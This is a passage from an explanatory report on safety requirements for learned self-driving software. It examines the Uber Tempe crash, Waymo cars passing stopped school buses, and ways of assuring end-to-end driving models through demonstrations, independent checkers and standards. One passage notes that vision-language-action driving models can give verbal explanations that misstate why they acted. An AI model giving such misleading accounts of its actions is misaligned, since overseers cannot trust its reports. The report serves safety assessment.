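|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
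| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away and the car still had room to stop. From 71 km/h, it could have stopped in 28 metres at the hardest braking Uber allowed, or in 70 metres at the gentle 2.8 m/s² that would justify the 50-metre requirement for the crossing. The car hit her even though its sensors would have met a requirement to detect every object at 50 metres.

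#### A false assumption about pedestrians

The software predicted an object's path partly from the usual goal for that type of object, such as following its lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crossings, and the NTSB concludes that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Gauerhof and colleagues make a similar assumption for their crossing, but they state it, so a reviewer can see that their requirements do not cover a road like the one in Tempe.

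Uber had good reason to know that the assumption was false. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered such encounters. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on that stretch, which has no pavement, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. The woman was crossing unlawfully and had taken methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement. The hazard still includes her, because a car that must not hit pedestrians must also avoid those who break the law.

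The written assumption would have been easy to correct. Data requirements derived from it would not have helped, however many images of people at crossings they called for.

#### What more training data could have changed

The changing labels are the one part of the sequence that more training data might have improved. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and recalculated its path without them. More images of people pushing bicycles might have produced a steady label, and the software could then have kept her movement history. When it consistently classified an object as a pedestrian, it could sometimes predict a crossing from the object's observed speed.

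That explanation cannot be confirmed because the NTSB does not describe the training data. Its report is also not entirely clear about why the system never applied the label "pedestrian". One passage attributes this to the missing provision for people outside crossings, while another says that the system could identify pedestrians but did not predict that they would cross there. If the second passage is right, the missing provision affected only the predicted path, and the wrong labels need a separate explanation.

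Another repair needed no new images. If the software had kept her earlier positions whenever the label changed, it could have detected that the same object was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber made this change after the crash.

#### Braking and the operator

Perfect labels would not have changed how the car handled an emergency. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software suppressed braking for one second when it detected a danger that called for harder braking than its limits allowed. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a crash after that second, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

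The suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum. Even without the suppression, the car would have hit her at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed to about 37 km/h. By these estimates, which ignore any other delay in the brakes, the limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered more at this point than the suppression alone.

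Volvo's emergency braking system was switched off while Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

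With these safeguards limited or disabled, the safety argument depended on the operator watching the road. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television show. According to the NTSB, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening would have stopped in time. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017 and rarely checked recordings of its operators.

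The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, but does not list training data. Uber reported that, in its own simulation, its September 2018 software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and stopped in time. But that version changed the classification, the path prediction and the braking rules together, so engineers would have to replay the crash with one change at a time to learn which would have been sufficient.

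### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the district's account of one car that passed "while the student was still in the road". Atlanta's schools counted six. Waymo said no collisions occurred.

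#### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its account in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release on 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

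On this account, the cars had recognised that they should yield, and the error arose later, when the requirement to stay stopped for the bus conflicted with the requirement to get out of its way. The old prediction method had apparently kept this conflict from showing, but nobody had explicitly required a new method to do the same. Waymo's repair gives priority to staying stopped. This is more robust than improving the predictions, because it should keep the car stopped even when a prediction is wrong.

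In the filing, Waymo does not mention training data. Nor does it say whether the changed prediction method was a learned model, or whether the change involved a new network, new data or new rules. Data may have played a part, but Waymo's explanation does not establish that it did.

The explanation also does not settle the cause of every case. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had counted 20 violations by 1 December. The other cases may have had the same cause without appearing in Waymo's count, or they may have had different causes.

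#### The fix and the violations that followed

Waymo installed the software fix between 5 and 17 November, so all 3,067 affected vehicles already had it when the company filed the recall. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying the company believed the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area".

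Austin's officials were not satisfied. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports five more incidents in November, which the district says happened after Waymo announced software updates. Some of the cars may still have been waiting for the final version. That would not explain the 20th citation, which the district says came after 17 November, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

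The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the cars complied with the law. The district says Waymo refused. In REAL's terms, the restriction would have temporarily changed W by removing most stopped school buses from the conditions in which the cars operated. Such a restriction works even if nobody has found the cause.

Waymo also held a data-collection event with the district but has not made public how it used the data. The company could have trained a model on the recordings, tested existing software with them, or used them to examine how its cars perceive lights and stop arms. The conclusion to draw from later violations depends on how the recordings were used. If Waymo trained on them, the data may have been unsuitable or too few, or the fault may have been outside the trained model. If it used them only for testing,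 the violations would not be evidence about the data's value for training. It is also unknown whether any software release depended on the event.

#### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while students were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. The empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

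This failure differs from the one in the recall report. The November fix ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way, but that ranking may not help if the car accepts a person's word that no active school bus is there. The assistant's answer was wrong, but NTSB has not published what the assistant could see, how long the assistant had to decide, or whether the car's own perception had detected the lights and the arms. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained another violation two days later.

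If a car relies on remote assistants, the derivation has to include their error rate. Suppose cars ask for help at one stopped bus in ten, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to one in 100 of these requests. The cars would then pass one bus in 1,000 even if the software worked perfectly. Engineers could reduce this risk by requiring a second assistant to agree before the car moves, but two people looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake. It is safer for the car to stay stopped as long as its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says.

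#### The recall query

NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026, as Chen (2026) reports in *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, most of the incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy on 17 November 2025. The query is meant to determine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

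Most of the reported violations occurred after the fix, so they continued, but they did not necessarily become more frequent. The period after the fix was much longer than the one before it, and schools may have reported more cases once the problem was well known. Calculating a rate would require the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period, which is not public.

Waymo's reply has the same limitation. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's statement that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it. To show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo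 would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation and a reliable way to detect violations.

It is also unclear which requirement Waymo wants to meet. The law requires every driver to stop for school buses, but the company compares its cars with human drivers, who sometimes fail to stop too. A large fleet could compare well with human drivers and still break the law many times.

To locate the remaining failures, investigators need to know, for each incident, whether the car detected the bus, the lights and the stop arm, what it predicted the bus would do, whether it asked a remote assistant, and which rule released it from the stop. They could then replay the incident and correct one of these steps at a time. If the car stays stopped only when they correct the detections, they should examine the detector and its training data. If it drives on even with perfect detections,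 more images of school buses will not be enough to fix the failure.

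## Driving models that are not divided into components

To replay a crash with perfect detections, engineers need a point in the software where they can replace the detector's output. Some driving systems have no such point. In end-to-end driving, one neural network turns sensor data into a path for the car, or even into steering and braking commands. Developers often train it by imitation, adjusting the network until its path matches the one a recorded driver took. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems.

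The hazard analysis, the safety goal and the ODD don't depend on how the software is built, so engineers can derive them as before. But they can't allocate a miss rate to a pedestrian detector if the model has no such component, so the requirement applies to the whole manoeuvre.

### Three kinds of end-to-end model

Abbaspour and colleagues divide end-to-end systems into three families. In systems such as UniAD, separate modules detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, but developers can train them together with a combined loss such as

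L = L_path + λ₁·L_detection + λ₂·L_prediction.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the intermediate tasks count. Training on errors in the planned path also changes the detection module, which may improve the driving at the expense of the detections. In the SparseDrive experiment, for example, the collision rate of the planned paths fell, but the standard detection score fell slightly too.

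Engineers can still measure such a module's miss rate, but it no longer supports the same conclusion, because the satisfaction argument assumed that the planning software brakes whenever the detector reports someone in the car's path. Programmers could write that rule into conventional software and check it. A learned planner may ignore a person the detection module has reported. It may also stop for someone the module missed, if it receives other signals from inside the network.

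An experiment by MIT and the robotaxi company Motional showed that this can happen. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes CW-Net, which makes a planner act only on concepts that people can read, such as "Close to Cyclist". During a road test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but CW-Net's display showed that the experimental planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A backup safety system was braking the car. A tester who recorded only the detection and the stop would have passed the planner.

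Systems in the second family have no explicit perception tasks, so engineers can test only the path or the commands. The third family uses vision-language models, which process images and text. Those that also produce driving actions are called vision-language-action (VLA) models. A passenger may be able to give them instructions, and they can generate verbal explanations of their actions. These explanations may be wrong about the cause, so "I stopped for the pedestrian" is weak evidence that the pedestrian caused the stop.

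| Step of the derivation | Jointly trained modules | No readable outputs | VLA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards, safety goal, ODD | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, plus hazards from instructions |
| Requirement on pedestrian detection | Testable, but does not ensure that the car yields | None | None, unless the model also outputs detections |
| Model targets | Miss rate and rate of failed manoeuvres | Rate of failed manoeuvres | Rate of failed manoeuvres and of wrongly followed instructions |
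| Data requirements | Labelled pedestrians and demonstrations | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, some paired with text |

The calculation from permitted injuries to permitted wrong reactions applies to all three families, because it concerns what the car does. Engineers can no longer reduce the amount of testing by testing redundant sensors separately, because a single network has no separately tested parts whose failure rates they can multiply. To show at most one wrong reaction in 100,000 encounters, the team would need the full 300,000 encounters without a failure for this one manoeuvre.

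### Turning "yield at a crossing" into requirements on demonstrations

Suppose that a team trains a network with no readable outputs for a zebra crossing in the UK. The requirement that the car stop for a crossing pedestrian becomes three requirements on the manoeuvre:

- **Y1:** If a person is crossing or waiting to cross, the car stops before the line and stays there until the person has left its path.
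- **Y2:** If a person steps out too late for a gentle stop, the car brakes as hard as necessary, up to its physical limit.
- **Y3:** If nobody is crossing or waiting to cross, the car does not stop.

Each one also needs a permitted failure rate and the conditions in which it holds. Y3 adds the "only if" half that Gauerhof and colleagues left out of their example.

In imitation learning, the recorded driver's path is the label, so a driver who fails to yield creates a labelling error. Suppose drivers are approaching a crossing at 36 km/h and are 20 metres from the stop line when a person steps onto the crossing. Nine out of ten brake evenly and stop at the line after four seconds. The tenth drives on and covers 40 metres in that time. A network that minimises squared error learns the average position, 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 metres, which would put the car two metres past the line, on the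 crossing. Networks that choose among several possible paths avoid this averaging but may learn that driving on is an acceptable choice.

The team could therefore write these data requirements:

- **D1 (who is crossing):** Each data set includes every type of pedestrian on the project's list, among them children, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles, crossing from both sides.
- **D2 (how the driver behaved):** In every demonstration of yielding, the driver stops before the line, waits until the person has left the car's path, and brakes no later than a one-second reaction would allow.
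- **D3 (first in line):** In at least half of the demonstrations for each type of pedestrian, no vehicle ahead is braking or stopped.
- **D4 (no need to yield):** The data include empty crossings and people who stand nearby without wanting to cross, and the driver continues.

The share in D3 is only illustrative, but the requirement addresses a known weakness. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, a 2026 paper on correcting such models, cites findings that they often rely on statistical patterns instead of the traffic facts that determine safety. If most recorded drivers stop behind another car, the network can learn to stop for brake lights, and may then fail to yield with no car ahead.

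#### Which near misses to keep

A near miss can show excellent driving or careless driving. To separate them, the team can rearrange the stopping-distance formula to find the deceleration that an attentive driver would have needed,

a = v² / (2·(d − v·t)),

where d is now the distance to the line when the person's intention became visible, and t is the driver's reaction time. The following invented recordings are from a car at 48 km/h, with t set to one second:

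| Recording | Distance d | Deceleration needed | Driver's braking | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes early | 50 m | 2.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | Keep |
| Driver looks away, then stops just in time | 50 m | 2.4 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | Replace the driver's path |
| Child runs out from behind a van and the driver stops | 25 m | 7.6 m/s² | 7.7 m/s² | Keep as an example for Y2 |
| Driver passes in front of a waiting person | 50 m | 2.4 m/s² | none | Replace the driver's path |

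The recording with the child is probably the most valuable in the table, but a filter that removed all hard braking would delete it. If the filter removed only collisions, it would keep the recording of the inattentive driver.

The team should not simply discard the two bad demonstrations. If every recorded driver brakes early, the network never learns what to do when the car is close to the crossing and still travelling fast, and a small error by the network can put the car in that situation. Waymo's learning loop deals with this by generating better alternatives to flagged behaviour. But once the new path departs from the recorded one, the later camera images no longer match the car's position, so the developers have to simulate matching images or use only the first moments of the new path. Waymo also reports that it now has far more driverless recordings than manual ones. A team in that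 position has to apply D2 to its own software's driving as well as to people's.

#### Labels and acceptance tests

The network can learn from the recorded path alone, but nobody can check D1 to D4 without labels. Annotators have to record the pedestrian's type, their position in each frame, the first frame in which their intention was visible, and any vehicle ahead. They also have to judge the driver by what was visible at the time. For example, a driver who slowed for somebody waiting at the kerb was right to do so even if that person then turned away.

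Missing labels are as harmful here as they were for the detector. If an annotator overlooks a person on the crossing, a recording of a driver who failed to yield passes D4 because the crossing appears to be empty. The team therefore still needs a limit on how many pedestrians annotators overlook, even though the network does not output pedestrian detections.

Annotators should also label why the driver slowed down. Abbaspour and colleagues describe "Chain of Causation" annotations, which link evidence in the scene to the driving decision. These labels would help with D3, but they are partly guesses, because a recording doesn't show what the driver was thinking.

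For acceptance, the team can't just compare the network's path with a recorded one. On average over all driving, a network that ignores pedestrians may score well because most driving involves no crossing. Waymo also considers replayed recordings insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to the car. The tests need a closed-loop simulator, in which the car's actions affect what happens next:

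| Test | Pass condition | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Different people cross in each listed group | 299 encounters per group without a failure, for a limit of 1% | The car fails to yield to some people |
| Same scene without the person | The car continues | It stops at every crossing |
| Same scene without the vehicle ahead | The car still stops | It was following the other vehicle |
| A person steps out at decreasing distances | The car stops wherever physics permits, and otherwise brakes fully | It has learned only gentle stops |
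| Selected scenes on a test track with dummies | Same result as in the simulator | The simulated images misled the test |

The paired scenes partly replace the missing detector output. If removing the person is the only change and the car stops yielding, the person must have influenced its decision. This holds only if the editing leaves no other trace, such as a shadow.

### How developers propose to show that such models are safe

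#### Keeping intermediate outputs readable

Waymo trains its model end to end but keeps outputs that engineers can read. According to Waymo, the modules exchange learned signals as well as explicit objects, attributes and road elements, and the explicit ones make it possible to validate the driving while the car is on the road. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that a single undivided model is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. His colleague Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, and that a network trained this way can still have modules.

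Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, disagrees. He says Tesla used a modular system because it was easier to debug, then found it very difficult to write human values into code. Dolgov partly agrees, since he also thinks no list of variables is sufficient for good driving. But that is a reason to let other signals pass between the modules alongside the readable ones, as Waymo does. The stronger objection is that a readable list may have little influence on the planned path. CW-Net addresses this by making the planner depend on readable concepts, and Tomov reports less than a 1% difference in driving performance. The concepts can still be wrong. In another test, the car kept stopping for a vehicle that did not exist, although the display showed why it was stopping.

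#### Adding an independent check

A separate system can check each planned path before the car follows it. The Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside what Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* calls a "parallel classical safety stack". Kani cites the car's top Euro NCAP result for 2025, but that rating also covers crash protection and does not measure the second stack's contribution. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the same principle for the company's Alpamayo driving model.

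Waymo calls its validation layer "non-negotiable". The layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, but it is also based on AI, so Waymo has to assure a second learned system.

To reject a path that would hit a pedestrian, a checker must locate the pedestrian. It therefore needs a detector, with a miss rate and data requirements, even though the driving model no longer has a separate one. This detector may be the best place to apply the derivation in an end-to-end car. As with two sensors, the benefit of adding the checker depends on how often it and the driving model miss the same people.

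Public descriptions do not make clear how independent the checkers are. According to Waymo, the decoder that generates paths in its foundation model also outputs signals for validating them. The rule-based guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* depends more clearly on the model it checks. It applies five rules, each limiting throttle, brake or steering, and replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It works with any end-to-end model that exposes its scene signals, but if those signals omit a pedestrian, the guard cannot respond to that pedestrian.

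#### Relying on system-level evidence

Evidence about the whole car's behaviour does not depend on its architecture. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers cannot just "pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants an architecture that remains end-to-end and supports a "behavioral safety case". Understanding AI reports that Wayve's design also includes a "safety expert sub-system", but it found no details of how the sub-system works.

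The Dutch vehicle authority RDW used system-level evidence to assess Tesla's FSD Supervised. It tested the system for more than a year and a half on a track and on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* mentions over 1,000 test runs by RDW and a comparison of European driving data from Teslas with and without the system. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) reports that the system received provisional national approval on 10 April 2026.

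Even if all 1,000 runs had been independent crossings without a failure, they would show only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That may be acceptable when a driver is watching, and RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible. The driving data also measure the driver and the software together, so a failure to yield may not appear in the data if the driver brakes in time. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council asks RDW to publish its evidence, particularly for any benefit beyond the crash-avoidance systems that EU law already requires.

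Waymo also relies on system-level evidence, so it combines all three approaches. It says nothing can substitute for driverless miles. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale, but he gave no failure rates. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with its long head start. Waymo's school-bus violations show that readable outputs and a validation layer do not prevent every failure.

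Research on end-to-end models has not produced stronger guarantees. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public papers offer better benchmark results but no formal guarantee. For example, *DriveSafer* (2026) reduced catastrophic failures on the NAVSIM benchmark by 48% by using safety-related losses and guiding the model while it plans, but its developers have not tested it on a vehicle yet. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) attempts to prove limits on how a network will steer in conditions that fall between the tested ones. Its evidence comes from two simulated roads, and the network controls only the steering, so the result cannot show that a car will brake for a pedestrian.

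### How far ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS apply

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems and AI models in road vehicles, as Skoglund and colleagues explain, so an end-to-end model falls within its scope. Werling and colleagues criticise the missing breakdown of the vehicle's risk limit, but this is a smaller problem for such a model because the team does not have to divide the limit between perception and planning. The team still has to derive a limit for each manoeuvre, and nearly all of that limit is then allocated to the model.

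The specification's data properties also need broader definitions. "Accuracy" covers the quality of labels, but for demonstrations it must include whether the driver behaved correctly. Published examples offer little help. Abbaspour and colleagues' primary use case is an end-to-end driver-assistance system, but the sample requirements discussed earlier concern labelled images and hidden pedestrians.

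Developers can apply AMLAS by treating the whole driving model as the ML component. They would write manoeuvre requirements in the second stage of AMLAS and requirements like D1 to D4 in the third. Verification is harder to adapt, because stored images can test a detector but don't change when the car brakes late. The independent testers would have to supply new scenarios and people for a simulator, and repeat some of the tests on a track. Their verdict would also apply only to the version they tested. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier validation of its parts obsolete, so joint training undermines any plan to approve the modules once and reuse the result.

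*UniSTPA* (2025) extends STPA to data preparation and training, so engineers can use it to find data requirements that the crossing example misses. In a highway case study, it traced hazards to data quality, network design and training objectives without needing a separate detector.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models in vehicles. It examines response time and value alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend), and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers alignment in only a few short sections.

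### Two partial safety cases

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Wayve, presents part of a safety case for the company's AV2.0 system. It replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements, and adds a supporting claim that those requirements are complete and correct. It then divides the argument by development phase and by factors such as people, methods and materials. A full case would have at least 150 parts.

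The published parts are more like a checklist than a demonstration of safety. The evidence for the requirements phase includes documents defining the ODD and the car's behaviour, a traceability matrix and a score for the data set. The evidence for testing includes the CVs of the test staff. An assessor could use the structure to find a missing document, but would need test results to judge whether the car yields to pedestrians. Chen and colleagues say that developers of end-to-end systems can hardly rely on standards alone, because validated standards for these systems are lacking.

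In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) present a partial safety case for SimLingo, a VLA model that drives in the CARLA simulator using only a camera. They extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction. Their argument patterns cover rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones in situations such as turning, overtaking and reversing.

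This adds a hazard that the crossing requirements do not include. A passenger may say "drive on" while somebody is still on the crossing. The demonstrations would have to show the car staying stopped in that case, and moving when the passenger says the same words at an empty crossing. Otherwise the model could learn to always obey the instruction or always ignore it.

The case gives much less support for SimLingo's perception. One goal in the case is that the model processes camera information "properly", which gives testers no limit to apply. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistent perception and ambiguous or hostile instructions to later work. A model could therefore satisfy both instruction patterns and still fail to yield to a pedestrian when the passenger says nothing.
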